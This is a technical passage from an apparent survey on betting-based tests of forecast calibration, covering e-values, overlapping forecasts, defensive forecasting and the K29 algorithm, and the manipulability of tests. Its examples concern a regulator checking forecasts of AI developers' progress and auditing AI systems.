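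Skeptic may also lack the information needed to find a forecast's faults. Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026), in *Bet on Features*, prove that if forecasts are calibrated relative to what a bettor knows, no strategy systematically grows that bettor's capital, even when a better-informed bettor could exploit faults in the forecasts. They tested Chronos-2, a popular forecasting model, on sales data from 1,115 shops. For each shop, the model forecast the level that sales would stay below with a given probability. For probabilities in the middle of the range, bettors who knew only how often sales had fallen below the forecasts rarely found a fault. Bettors who also knew which days had promotions, or which were Saturdays, found faults far more often. An outside auditor of AI forecasts who does not know the developer's computing budget or release plans may, like the less-informed bettors,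 miss faults.

Antonov and colleagues also show when a bettor will succeed. If some fixed rule for turning the available information into stakes has a steady edge κ over the forecasts, a bettor who learns fast enough from the results will reach the target with probability one. The expected wait is at most

n + 1/(2κ²)

where n depends on the target and on how quickly the bettor learns. For forecasts of a median, κ is at most 0.0625, so the second term is at least 128 rounds. A bettor may well succeed sooner, but this bound offers little reassurance to someone with forty forecasts.

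The test can also fail if the developer issues the forecasts itself, because in the protocol Reality sees Skeptic's bet before settling the outcome. A developer could announce 50% every time, prevent the event whenever Skeptic bought tickets, and let it happen whenever Skeptic sold them. Skeptic would never win a bet, even though the forecasts contained no information. A regulator who lets developers forecast their own progress would therefore want to keep the bets secret until the outcomes are settled.

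### Testing calibration with bets

Some forecasts assign probabilities across a range of possible results, as a forecast of next year's benchmark score might. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) adapts the betting test to these forecasts. For each actual result, the test calculates z, the probability the forecast gave to lower results. If the forecast gave a 90% chance to scores below the one the model achieved, z is 0.9. For calibrated forecasts, the z values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

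Skeptic bets on where the next value will fall by drawing a curve f over the interval from 0 to 1, with an area of 1 underneath it. The capital then changes to

K(n) = K(n − 1) × f(z(n))

If the values are evenly spread, the expected height of the curve is its area, 1, so the bet is fair. A Skeptic who thinks the forecasts are too low might draw f(z) = 2z. A value of 0.9 would then multiply the capital by 1.8, and a value of 0.2 would multiply it by 0.4. Arnold and colleagues let Skeptic redraw the curve after every result to fit the values up to that point. In simulations with 360 forecasts, this method detected faulty forecasts about as often as standard tests if it could stop as soon as the capital reached 20, but it did worse when only the final capital counted.

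They also tested weather forecasts for 22 German stations. At Schwerin, betting against one-day wind forecasts raised Skeptic's capital above 10 million by the end of 2011, but it later fell almost to zero. The forecasts were biased throughout, and the capital fell because the direction of the bias changed at the end of 2011 while Skeptic kept betting on the old one. Over the whole period the two biases nearly cancelled out, so the full record looked well calibrated. Because Ville's inequality applies to the highest capital reached, the peak in 2011 was enough to reject the forecasts. A developer that changes its strategy could produce the same pattern, with forecasts too low in some years and too high in others.

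### When forecasts overlap

In the protocol, each outcome arrives before the next forecast, but many useful forecasts overlap. Someone who forecasts every quarter whether an event will happen within a year has several forecasts open at once, and multiplying the results of the bets can then produce false evidence.

Suppose two forecasts of 50%, issued one quarter apart, depend on the same release, so that either both events happen or neither does. Both forecasts are right. Skeptic stakes everything on the event both times. Each bet multiplies Skeptic's money by 2 or 0, with an expected value of 1. But the product of the two multipliers is 4 with probability one half and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 2. With four such forecasts, the expected product would be 8. Step 1 of Ville's proof fails here because the first outcome determines the second, which was still uncertain when the second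 forecast was issued.

Arnold and colleagues give a correction. Let h be the number of rounds between a forecast and its outcome, and let E(l) be the factor by which the bet that ends in round l changes the stake. They divide the record into h separate sequences, each containing every h-th forecast. Within a sequence, each outcome is available by the time the next forecast comes out, so multiplication is safe. The evidence at time T is the average over the sequences:

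e(T) = (1/h) × Σ Π E(l)

The product runs over the bets in one sequence up to time T, and the sum runs over the h sequences.

This average is an e-value on any date fixed in advance, but it is not an e-process. Somebody who decides when to stop may already have seen results that affect the open forecasts. One solution is to wait, after deciding to stop, until h − 1 more outcomes have arrived and to count those as well. The other is to apply a stricter threshold. The regulator takes the highest capital that each sequence has reached so far, averages these figures over the h sequences, and rejects the forecasts only if the average is at least

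e × log(h) / α

where e is about 2.718 and log is the natural logarithm. The factor e × log(h) is necessary because a running maximum can have an expected value above 1.

For year-ahead forecasts issued every quarter, h is 4 and the 5% threshold rises from 20 to about 75. Forty such forecasts form four sequences of ten. Even if Skeptic matched the result of the ten-round example in all four, the average would be 20.25, well below the threshold.

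Henzi and Ziegel (2021) took a more cautious approach in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*. They in effect value every open bet as if it will turn out as badly as possible. This lets the tester stop at any time, but it can discard most of the evidence.

The same fault can appear whenever the person deciding when to stop has information that the evidence does not take into account. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, simulated i.i.d. events, each with a 30% chance, and tested whether they were i.i.d. The test used only a summary of the data, but the simulation stopped at the first run of five non-events, which the summary does not reveal. Over 10,000 runs, the average e-value at the stopping point was 1.39, when it should have been at most 1. A regulator could make the same mistake by letting confidential test results influence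 when to end a check of public forecasts. Choe and Ramdas fix the problem with functions called adjusters, which turn the highest evidence so far into a smaller amount that remains valid under the extra information. The reduction is logarithmic, so very strong evidence survives it much better than weak evidence does.

### The test on inflation forecasts

Amadeo Grob, Maurizio Daniele and Johanna Ziegel applied these methods in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*. They built nine forecasting models for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, and checked monthly forecasts of inflation 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. They also ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check that is applied once to the complete record.

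The betting test was most useful when a model failed for only part of the period. One euro-area model, which summarises many economic series in a few common factors, passed the standard calibration test at one month ahead, with a p-value of 0.815. Skeptic's capital stayed near 1 for most of the record, then rose sharply from late 2022, after the pandemic had pushed up inflation, and reached about 10 million. The model had been far too confident during the inflation surge. Bayesian vector autoregressions, which forecast several economic series jointly from their past values, failed in a similar way in the United States during the 2008–2009 financial crisis. The evidence against them reached at least 10^15, yet the standard test did not reject their one-month forecasts.

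Grob and colleagues conclude that simple models were often the best calibrated, but their results for US forecasts one month ahead show clear miscalibration in three simple models. Betting against one of them, which projects a recent average forward, raised the bettor's capital to about 10^34.

The correction for overlapping forecasts weakens the test over longer horizons. For that simple averaging model in the euro area, the standard test rejected the 12-month forecasts with a p-value of 0.01, but the betting evidence against them did not grow. The correction splits the euro-area record of at most 175 monthly forecasts into twelve sequences, each with fewer than 15 results. Year-ahead forecasts of AI systems would have the same problem and a much shorter record.

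These results show that the test can detect a change in the economy, but not how it performs when people respond to forecasts. The researchers generated the forecasts from historical data, so nobody could have acted on them at the time.

### Comparing two forecasters

A regulator may care less about whether a forecaster is perfect than about which of two forecasters is better. Skeptic can bet on that too. In the method of Henzi and Ziegel, as Choe and Ramdas present it, the capital from betting that forecaster A beats forecaster B is

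K(n) = Π (1 + λ × d(i) / D(i))

Here d(i) is A's lead over B in round i, for instance in the Brier score, and D(i) is the lead A would have if the outcome favoured A. Skeptic chooses λ, which must be small enough that Skeptic cannot go into debt. If A gives the event a 60% chance and B gives it 40%, A leads by 0.2 if the event happens and trails by 0.2 if it does not. With λ = 0.5, Skeptic's capital rises or falls by half.

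The claim being tested is that A has no expected advantage in any round, so rejecting it shows only that A was better at some point. Choe and Ramdas test the more useful claim that A is no better than B on average. They also calculate a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each time, with a 95% probability that every interval contains the true average difference at its time.

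One study compared the baseball forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight with betting odds from Las Vegas over 25,165 games between 2010 and 2019. The odds were better on average, but it took about 10,000 games for this to become clear. The two sources seldom disagreed by much. Before the first game of the 2019 World Series, for example, FiveThirtyEight gave the Washington Nationals a 37.9% chance and the odds implied 34.9%.

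Baseball teams presumably do not play differently because of such forecasts, but a developer may react to one forecaster and not the other, which can make the comparison misleading. Suppose the regulator follows forecaster A, who says 60%. The regulator intervenes and the event does not happen. Forecaster B, who expected the intervention, said 10% and gets the better score. But if the regulator then switches to B and sees a forecast of 10%, it will not intervene, and the event may well happen.

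### Auditing an AI system by betting

Zhou and colleagues use bets to test an AI system itself rather than forecasts about it. Auditors often examine only 10 to 50 cases, choose each one in light of earlier results, and stop when they think they have seen enough. The betting protocol allows all of this, whereas standard statistics has trouble with it.

The audit tests two opposed null hypotheses, which are claims that stand until the evidence rejects them:

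- The model's null hypothesis is that the system has no failure mode. For every type of input that makes up at least, say, 5% of all inputs, its average score is at or above a required level q.
- The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of m tests and keep choosing inputs from failing groups from then on.

Rejecting the model's null means the auditor has found a weakness, while rejecting the auditor's null means the system has passed this particular audit.

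To bet against the model's null, the auditor picks a group of inputs on which the model might do poorly and bets on a success rate below the required one. If the required rate is 85% and the auditor bets on 60%, a wrong answer multiplies the capital by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.7, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.7. Four wrong answers and two right ones bring the capital to about 25 times its starting value, enough to reject the null at the 5% level.

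Passing a system takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that with fewer than m results, no valid statistical test can reject the auditor's null more often than its permitted error rate, because the auditor might still find a weakness with the remaining tests. After m results, the auditor's capital grows when the system does well on the inputs the auditor considers most likely to make it fail.

In one experiment, a simulated system answered science questions well except in chemistry. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 questions. Auditors who had to find it generally needed more, though the paper reports that some audits reached a conclusion after about 20. In another experiment, a language model extracted facts about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst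 category. An auditor that learned from each result concentrated on the weak categories without being told in advance which they were.

Auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed systems that had a weakness, because they never looked in the right place. As the budget grows, passing shows that a system has no weakness only if the auditor is certain to eventually find any that exists.

Zhou and colleagues assume that scores are i.i.d. given the input, so a question must have the same chance of a correct answer whenever the auditor asks it. The auditor can therefore change strategy after every answer, but the system has to stay fixed. If a developer retrained its model after the tenth question, the first ten results would describe the old version, and a weakness found in them might no longer exist. The developer in the quarterly case keeps releasing new models, and each one would need a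 new audit that starts with a capital of 1. Skeptic's capital from betting against the forecasts can carry over between models, because those bets test the forecaster.

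## Forecasts built so that no continuous bet can profit

Betting can show that forecasts are bad, but Forecaster also needs to know what to announce instead. Vovk and colleagues showed in 2005 that Forecaster can work this out from the betting test. If Forecaster knows how many tickets Skeptic would buy at every price, Forecaster can look for a price at which Skeptic cannot gain and announce it as the forecast. They called this defensive forecasting. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) traces the idea to a 1976 paper by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Two other groups later rediscovered the idea.

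### The theorem and its proof

In the ordinary betting protocol, Skeptic bets after hearing the forecast. Here Skeptic has to commit first:

1. Skeptic announces a function S(p), the number of tickets to buy at each possible price p. A negative number means selling.
2. Forecaster announces p.
3. Reality, having seen both moves, announces the outcome y, which is 1 or 0.

Skeptic then gains S(p) × (y − p). The function must be continuous, so a tiny change in the price never makes the number of tickets jump. The theorem states that Forecaster can then choose the forecasts so that Skeptic's capital never grows, whatever Reality does:

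K(0) ≥ K(1) ≥ K(2) ≥ ...

The proof has three cases.

- If S(p) is positive at every price, Forecaster announces 100%. Skeptic pays 1 for tickets that can never pay more than 1.
- If S(p) is negative at every price, Forecaster announces 0%. Skeptic gives tickets away for nothing and may have to pay out on them.
- Otherwise S(p) is zero somewhere, because a continuous function cannot pass from positive to negative without crossing zero. Forecaster announces a price where it is zero, and Skeptic makes no bet.

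For example, suppose Skeptic believes the chance is 40% and buys S(p) = 0.4 − p tickets at price p, so Skeptic buys more when tickets are cheaper. If Forecaster announces 40%, Skeptic buys none.

In each case Skeptic makes no gain, whichever outcome occurs, so it does not matter whether Reality has seen the forecast. Unlike the Foster–Vohra method, defensive forecasting does not rely on a random draw that must be hidden from Reality.

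Forecaster can also face many tests at once. Skeptic can divide the starting money of 1 equally among ten continuous strategies. The combined strategy is still continuous, so Forecaster can keep the total from ever exceeding 1. If none of the ten accounts may go into debt, none can hold more than 1, which is ten times the 0.1 it started with.

### From past errors to the K29 algorithm

The simplest test asks whether the forecasts are right on average. Let E be the sum of the past errors, y − p. If E is positive, there have been more events than the forecasts implied, and Skeptic buys E tickets at any price. If E is negative, Skeptic sells. Skeptic's total gain is then the sum of the products of all pairs of errors, which also appears when one squares the sum of the errors:

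(sum of errors)² = sum of squared errors + 2 × Skeptic's gain

Because Forecaster keeps Skeptic's gain at or below zero and no squared error exceeds 1, the sum of the errors after T rounds is at most √T in absolute value. The average error therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows.

The forecasts are crude, however. Because S(p) does not depend on the price, Forecaster announces 100% when E is positive and 0% when it is negative. Perdomo and Recht point out that this amounts to repeating the previous outcome. If it rains every other day, Forecaster can announce 0% before every wet day and 100% before every dry one. Every forecast is then wrong, even though the average forecast of 50% matches how often it rains.

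A better test compares rounds with similar forecasts. For each possible forecast, Vovk and colleagues let Skeptic place small bets that count fully at that value and fade out gradually on either side. Some of these bets pay off if events are too frequent, others if they are too rare. When the researchers combined all the bets and let the stakes shrink towards zero, they arrived at a simple formula:

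S(p) = Σ k(p, p(i)) × (y(i) − p(i))

The sum runs over all past rounds. The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two forecasts are. In their experiments it was

k(p, q) = exp(−(p − q)² / 4σ²), with σ = 0.01

With this kernel, an error made at a forecast two percentage points from p counts for 37% of its size, and one made five points away counts for only 0.2%. If S(p) is positive, events have happened more often than predicted when the forecast was near p. Forecaster looks for a value of p around which the past errors balance.

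Finding that value takes little computation. If S(1) is zero or more, Forecaster announces 100%. Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or less, Forecaster announces 0%. If neither holds, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so Forecaster checks the midpoint of the interval, keeps the upper half if S is positive there and the lower half if not, and repeats. Ten steps locate the forecast to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

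This is the K29 algorithm, named after Andrei Kolmogorov's 1929 proof of the weak law of large numbers. Vovk's *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* describes a variant, K29*, that also pulls forecasts towards 50% and halves the guaranteed limit on the error.

In an experiment by Vovk and colleagues, K29 began by forecasting 1,000 random bits, each with an even chance of being 1. Its forecasts were almost the same as those of a standard rule based on the running frequency. The next 1,000 bits were all 0, and K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly. The 1,000 bits after that were all 1, and the forecasts rose again but slowed around 50%, where many of the earlier forecasts had been.

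The kernel can also take in other information, such as the size of the developer's latest training run. Forecaster then balances errors over past quarters that had both a similar forecast and a training run of similar size.

### Four rounds against a developer that reads the forecast

In the quarterly case, suppose the developer follows the blunt rule, crossing the threshold exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Forecaster uses K29 with the kernel k(p, q) = 1 − |p − q|, which is easier to work out by hand.

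| Round | Where S(p) is zero | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Skeptic's capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | everywhere | 50% | no event | −0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | nowhere; always negative | 0% | event | +1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | at 50% | 50% | no event | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | at 25% | 25% | event | +0.75 | 0.75 |

In round 1 there are no past errors, so any forecast will do, and Forecaster picks 50%. The developer holds back. In round 2 the only past error is −0.5, which gives

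S(p) = −0.5 × (1 − |p − 0.5|)

This is negative at every price, so Forecaster announces 0%. At that price Skeptic gives away a quarter of a ticket, and when the developer crosses the threshold, Skeptic pays 0.25.

By round 4 the errors at 50% add up to −1, and there is an error of +1 at 0%:

S(p) = (1 − p) − (1 − |p − 0.5|)

Below 50% this equals 0.5 − 2p, which is zero at 25%. Above 50% it is always −0.5. Forecaster therefore announces 25%, and Skeptic does not bet.

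The next five forecasts are about 58%, 36%, 54%, 40% and 53%. By rounds 20 and 21 they are 46.8% and 51.7%, and they keep approaching 50% from both sides. The ordinary calibration error still never falls below 0.5, but over rounds 11 to 20 the forecasts average 49% and the event happens half the time.

Vovk and colleagues argue that this drift towards 50% is inevitable when a defensive forecaster faces the blunt rule. A continuous test has to treat 49.99% and 50.01% almost alike, so it cannot detect that the event always follows one and never follows the other. An observer who reads the forecasts with limited precision cannot detect this either.

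### What the forecaster gives up

The theorem fails if Skeptic may use a sharp cut-off. Suppose Skeptic buys one ticket at any price below 50% and sells one at any other price. The number of tickets bought jumps from 1 to −1 without passing through zero, so Forecaster has no safe price. If Skeptic instead moves steadily from buying one ticket at 49% to selling one at 51%, Forecaster can announce 50%, where Skeptic makes no bet.

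Randomising restores protection against betting strategies with sharp cut-offs. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, proved that a forecaster who conceals each forecast until the outcome is settled can keep any announced betting strategy from making Skeptic infinitely rich. Vovk later derived this kind of result from the theorem for continuous strategies. Forecaster smooths Skeptic's strategy until it is continuous, finds a safe forecast for the smoothed strategy, and then draws the actual forecast from values close to it. For a yes-or-no event, two values are enough, and they can be as close together as Forecaster likes. As in the 2005 result, the draw must stay hidden from Reality until the outcome is settled.

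The regulator's own rule is a sharp cut-off. It intervenes at 50.01% and does nothing at 49.99%. Against the blunt rule, the defensive forecasts end up right around that cut-off. The event then happens in about half of all quarters, always when the regulator has decided not to act, even though the forecasts still pass every continuous test.

Perdomo and Recht prove that someone who acts on defensive forecasts as if they were true probabilities does almost as well in the long run as if they had always taken the single action that was best in hindsight. The proof requires the consequences of acting on a forecast to change continuously with the forecast, so it generally doesn't cover someone who intervenes only when the forecast crosses a fixed threshold.

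Foster and Hart suggest a way to avoid this problem. When carrying an umbrella is barely worthwhile, a traveller loses little by leaving it at home. Near that point, the traveller can choose at random, with the probability of carrying the umbrella rising gradually with the forecast chance of rain. Similarly, the regulator could intervene with a probability that rises from zero at a forecast of 45% to one at 55%. Nearly equal forecasts would then have nearly equal consequences, so continuous tests would cover what matters for the decision.

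The traveller's indifference does not fully apply to the regulator, because intervening can change whether the event happens. A gradual policy may still help by making the developer's reaction gradual too. If the probability of the event changes continuously with the forecast, defensive forecasts mostly settle near values that are still accurate once published.

### Smooth calibration and leaky forecasts

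Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, build the same tolerance for small differences into the definition of calibration. They describe a forecaster who announces 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99% on 100 others, of which 80 are rainy. The ordinary calibration error is about 0.33, even though for most purposes all 300 forecasts were 30% and it rained on 90 of the 300 days, exactly 30%.

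Smooth calibration pools such forecasts by giving each pair a weight Λ. The weight is 1 for identical forecasts and falls gradually as they move apart. One choice is a tent-shaped function,

Λ(q, p) = 1 − |q − p| / δ, or 0 if this is negative

With δ = 0.05, two forecasts one percentage point apart have a weight of 0.8, and forecasts five or more points apart have no influence on each other. For each round t, the weighted average error over the whole record is

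a(t) = Σ Λ(p(s), p(t)) × (y(s) − p(s)) / Σ Λ(p(s), p(t))

where both sums run over all rounds s. The smooth calibration error is the average size of a(t) over the T rounds. If Λ counted only identical forecasts, this would be the ordinary calibration error.

Foster and Hart call a forecasting method leaky if its guarantee still holds when Reality sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Such methods exist for smooth calibration but not for ordinary calibration. Foster and Hart prove that for any tolerance ε and any limit on how steeply Λ may fall, there is a deterministic method that keeps the error at or below ε from some round onwards, whatever Reality does. Because the method is deterministic, Reality can already work out each forecast in advance, so seeing it gives no advantage.

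Against the blunt rule, a forecaster can alternate between 50.01% and 49.99%. The outcomes then alternate too, and the smooth calibration error is close to zero. The theorem is much stronger than this example, because a single method has to work against every rule the developer might adopt. That method needs to remember only a fixed number of recent rounds.

These forecasts are easy to compute for a yes-or-no event but harder to compute when there are many possible outcomes. Hazan and Kakade, in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, show that an efficient general method for achieving a closely related kind of calibration with low error would also give an efficient way to compute approximate Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies from which no player gains much by deviating alone. They think an efficient way to compute these equilibria is unlikely to exist. A regulator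 who wants a probability for every combination of several capabilities may therefore find the guarantee impractical.

### Almost deterministic forecasts

*Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (Kakade and Foster, 2008) shows how to recover ordinary calibration from a public, deterministic forecast. Each user rounds the forecast privately and at random. If the published forecast is 23.87%, a user who wants whole percentages rounds to 24% with probability 0.87 and to 23% with probability 0.13, which keeps the average at 23.87%. In the long run, the rounded forecasts are calibrated up to a small error that depends on how coarsely the user rounds.

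Kakade and Foster call this "almost deterministic" and conclude that Reality cannot defeat the forecaster even if it almost knows the forecast. A developer could read the published number to any number of decimal places, as long as it did not know which way the user rounded.

The regulator only has to hide which way it rounded, which is much less than sealing a forecast until the end of the quarter, but it may be unable to do even that. When the forecast is just below 50%, the regulator's decision whether to intervene reveals which way it rounded, and the blunt rule drives forecasts towards 50%.

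### Correcting the past without foreseeing the future

Perdomo and Recht argue that a defensive forecaster needs only careful records of the past, not insight into the future. With the basic K29 formula, the forecaster uses only past forecasts and outcomes to set the next forecast so that it offsets earlier errors. If a regulator checks an average that the method was designed to control, such as the average error at forecasts near 30%, the result will be close to what it would have been if each outcome had been drawn at random with the forecast probability. This holds even if the developer chose every outcome after reading the forecast.

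Their most extreme example is a forecaster who must name a limit for each result so that 90% of results fall at or below their limits. For a benchmark scored from 0 to 100, the forecaster can name 100 nine times out of ten and 0 the tenth time. If no model scores exactly zero, the limits hold exactly 90% of the time, and the forecaster never has to look at a result.

A probability produced like this need not express anyone's belief. In round 2 of the hand-worked example, Forecaster announced 0% after seeing a single quarter without an event, which is too little evidence for certainty. If the regulator asked why the forecast in round 6 was 36%, Forecaster could explain only that 36% balanced the earlier errors, and could give no reason based on training runs or model capabilities. Foster and Hart suggest checking the records of well-known forecasters to see whether their new errors tend to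 offset their old ones.

Vovk points out that forecasts can match observed frequencies better than the true probabilities do, and the same can be expected of K29*. If a forecaster announces the true probability of 50% for each of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads will typically differ from the expected 5,000 by about 50. If the forecaster instead announces 50% once and then repeats the previous result each time, the number of heads will differ from the sum of the forecasts by exactly one half, even though the later forecasts are completely confident and wrong about half the time. The true probability does have the better (lower) Brier score in this example, at 0.25 against about 0.5. Vovk has little doubt that true probabilities are more useful, but says it remains unclear why.

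The defenders reply that a forecast can only be good relative to a stated evaluation. If repeating the last outcome passes the test, the regulator has chosen a poor test and should choose a stricter one. Perdomo and Recht show that a forecaster can combine several aims by adding their kernels. For example, it can be smoothly calibrated and also achieve a Brier score close to that of the best linear formula based on data such as computing budgets. This guarantee is of little use unless some such formula predicts the developer's results well, which no algorithm can determine in advance. Knowledge of AI systems therefore matters in choosing the data and the formulas to compete with.

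In Vovk and Shafer's framework, the requirement that probabilities resist any betting strategy "defines their very meaning", so a forecast does not also have to report a belief.

The reply is convincing as long as the evaluation covers what the user of the forecasts needs. A weather service can add tests until its forecasts serve most purposes. But the regulator with a fixed threshold needs the forecasts to be right on each side of 50% separately. No forecaster can guarantee that if the developer can read the forecasts first.

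## The view that passing a test does not show knowledge

The methods that guarantee calibration work even for a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject. This helps anyone who has to issue forecasts, but it is a problem for a regulator who wants to find out whether a forecaster understands AI systems. If an ignorant forecaster can always pass a test, passing it is no evidence of expertise. Since the late 1990s, economists have studied which tests have this weakness and what a tester must give up to avoid it.

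### What calibration leaves out

If it rains every other day, a forecaster who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days and one who always says 50% are both calibrated. The first beats the second only on the refinement score R. Foster and Hart separate two parts of a forecaster's job: deciding which days belong in the same group, which refinement measures, and choosing the number for each group, which calibration measures. R is the best Brier score anyone could get by keeping the groups and changing the numbers.

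Grouping days well takes knowledge. Suppose rain usually lasts exactly two days, so the chance of rain is 90% after the first wet day and 10% after the second. A forecaster who has noticed this puts the two kinds of day in separate groups, and the outcomes within each group have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the forecaster says 50% on all of these days, the variance is about 0.25. No bookkeeping rule can guarantee the lower figure, because there may be no pattern to find. If a fair coin toss decided whether it rained each day, R would be close to 0.25 for any forecaster who used only a few different numbers.

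This also makes it hard to set a pass mark. The best possible score depends on how unpredictable the process is, which the regulator does not know. A Brier score of 0.25 is the best anyone can expect for a fair coin, but a poor result for rain that falls exactly every other day. Foster and Vohra make the same point about the logarithmic score, another standard measure of accuracy. They conclude that such scores are good for comparing two forecasters but cannot validate a single one.

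### Passing every test on a list

A regulator could instead demand calibration on many selections of rounds. Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, showed that a forecaster can meet such demands without any knowledge. For any list of checking rules that select rounds by past outcomes, a single forecasting scheme passes every rule, whatever the outcomes. The list may be infinite, as long as the rules can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

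The scheme extends the approachability method behind Foster's calibration rule by keeping a separate tally of errors for each checking rule. Because Lehrer's rules do not depend on the current forecast, the scheme needs no random draw and works even if Reality reads every forecast before acting. The theorem of Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra also covers rules that depend on the current forecast, such as "rounds after an event in which the forecast was between 30% and 40%", and the forecaster has to randomise to pass these.

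Foster and Vohra explain why satisfying all these rules does not show knowledge. The forecaster can be sure that, at some distant date, past forecasts will agree with past outcomes, but the next forecast may still be far from the true probability.

### Why a cleverer test does not help

In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved a result about all tests of a certain kind, not just calibration tests. Foster and Vohra describe two properties that a regulator would want:

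- The test gives its verdict after a fixed number of rounds, using the forecasts and outcomes from those rounds.
- The test passes the truth. If the forecasts are the correct probabilities, they pass with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the true process is.

Sandroni showed that for every such test there is a randomised method that passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes. The forecaster has to know the test but not the process that generates the outcomes. Such a test is called manipulable.

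The proof is the minimax proof of the Foster–Vohra theorem with the test's verdict in place of the calibration error. If Reality announced its strategy first, Forecaster could reply with the probabilities that the strategy implies. These would be the true probabilities, so they would pass with probability at least 1 − ε. Forecaster has such a reply to every strategy because the regulator chose a test that the truth is likely to pass, whatever it is. The minimax theorem then gives Forecaster a randomized strategy that passes with high probability whatever Reality does, which makes the test manipulable.

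Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, removed the fixed time limit. Their theorem covers tests that may run forever but reject bad forecasts after a finite number of rounds, provided the tests ignore anything the forecaster would have said about futures that did not occur. Each rejection then depends on only finitely many forecasts, so the minimax theorem can be applied to an endless game. An ignorant forecaster can pass with probability as close to 1 − ε as desired. Eran Shmaya showed in 2008 that the result also holds for tests that may take infinitely many rounds to reject.

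The betting test is also manipulable in this sense. Suppose the regulator publishes Skeptic's strategy and rejects the forecasts if Skeptic's capital ever reaches 20. Ville's inequality implies that correct forecasts pass with probability at least 95%, so an ignorant forecaster who randomises can pass with nearly the same probability.

In the quarterly case, the regulator receives one number at a time and never learns what the forecaster would have said if earlier quarters had gone differently. These theorems therefore apply to every test the regulator can run, unless it changes what it asks for.

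### Asking for the whole theory in advance

The regulator could ask for a complete theory at the start, giving the probability of the event after every possible history. For forty quarters, that means more than a trillion probabilities, though a formula could generate them. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that a test of whole theories can pass the true theory without being manipulable. Their proof assumed the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed such a test without this assumption in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009).

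Their test uses an infinite list of reference sequences, but a version with only one, the sequence in which the event never happens, shows the idea. The regulator uses the theory to find the first quarter t for which "no event up to quarter t, but an event later" has a probability of at most 5%, and rejects the theory if exactly this happens. If the theory gives the event an independent 20% chance every quarter, t is 14, because the chance of 14 quarters without the event is 4.4%.

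A true theory fails this test at most 5% of the time. An ignorant forecaster may pick a theory at random, but t is finite for every theory, so for some number N the forecaster has at least a 99% chance of picking a theory whose t is N or less. If Reality produces N quiet quarters and then an event, the forecaster has at least a 99% chance of failing.

The test's verdict depends on what a forecaster would have said in futures that did not occur. Suppose two forecasters both say 0.1% for eleven quarters, and the event happens in the eleventh. If it had not happened, the first would have said 0% from then on and the second 50%. The test rejects the first forecaster's theory but not the second's, although their records are identical.

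The main drawback is that rejection can take a long time. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, proved that under any test that passes the true theory, an ignorant forecaster can put off rejection for any chosen number of rounds. In the simplified version, a theory that forecasts 0.1% per quarter until quarter 1,000 and 50% afterwards cannot fail in the first thousand quarters, let alone the first forty. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail even their full test, and they do not confidently recommend using it.

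### Narrowing what the forecaster may claim

The regulator could also drop the guarantee that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass, whatever those probabilities are. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* gives an example in which forecasts must not stay too close to 50% too often. In each round, the regulator divides the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome by 0.5. The forecaster passes if the final product of these ratios is at least a set level, such as 20.

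A forecast of 90% multiplies the product by 1.8 if the event happens and by 0.2 if it does not. An expert who correctly forecasts either 90% or 10% in each of forty rounds passes about 99% of the time. If a fair coin decides the outcomes instead, each ratio has an expected value of 1 whatever the forecast, so the product has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. All sequences of forty outcomes are then equally likely, so an ignorant forecaster's chance of passing, averaged over all of them, is at most 5%. There is therefore at least one sequence on which that forecaster's chance of passing is at most 5%.

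This test can work with forty forecasts, unlike the test of whole theories. But it fails an expert who knows that the right answer is usually close to 50%. An ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing, but still might. For example, anyone who says 10% every time will pass if the event never happens.

*A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) restricts the forecaster to processes in which the order of the outcomes does not affect their probability. It describes a test that uses only the forecasts actually made and that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. But Olszewski and Sandroni's result about delay applies even under this restriction. The restriction also fits AI developers badly, because when models keep improving, failures followed by successes are much more likely than the reverse.

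Limits on computing power can also stop an ignorant forecaster from passing a test. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test for outcomes that can encode a large number in binary, followed by its factors. If the correct factors appear, the test fails any forecaster who did not give them a high probability. An ignorant forecaster could be sure of passing only by factoring large numbers, and Foster and Vohra thought it unlikely that an efficient method exists. But quarterly capability results do not contain puzzles of this kind, and Foster's calibration rule requires only a tally. Foster and Vohra's advice to be sceptical when a simple test is passed by a vastly more complicated forecaster may be more useful here.

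### Comparing rival experts

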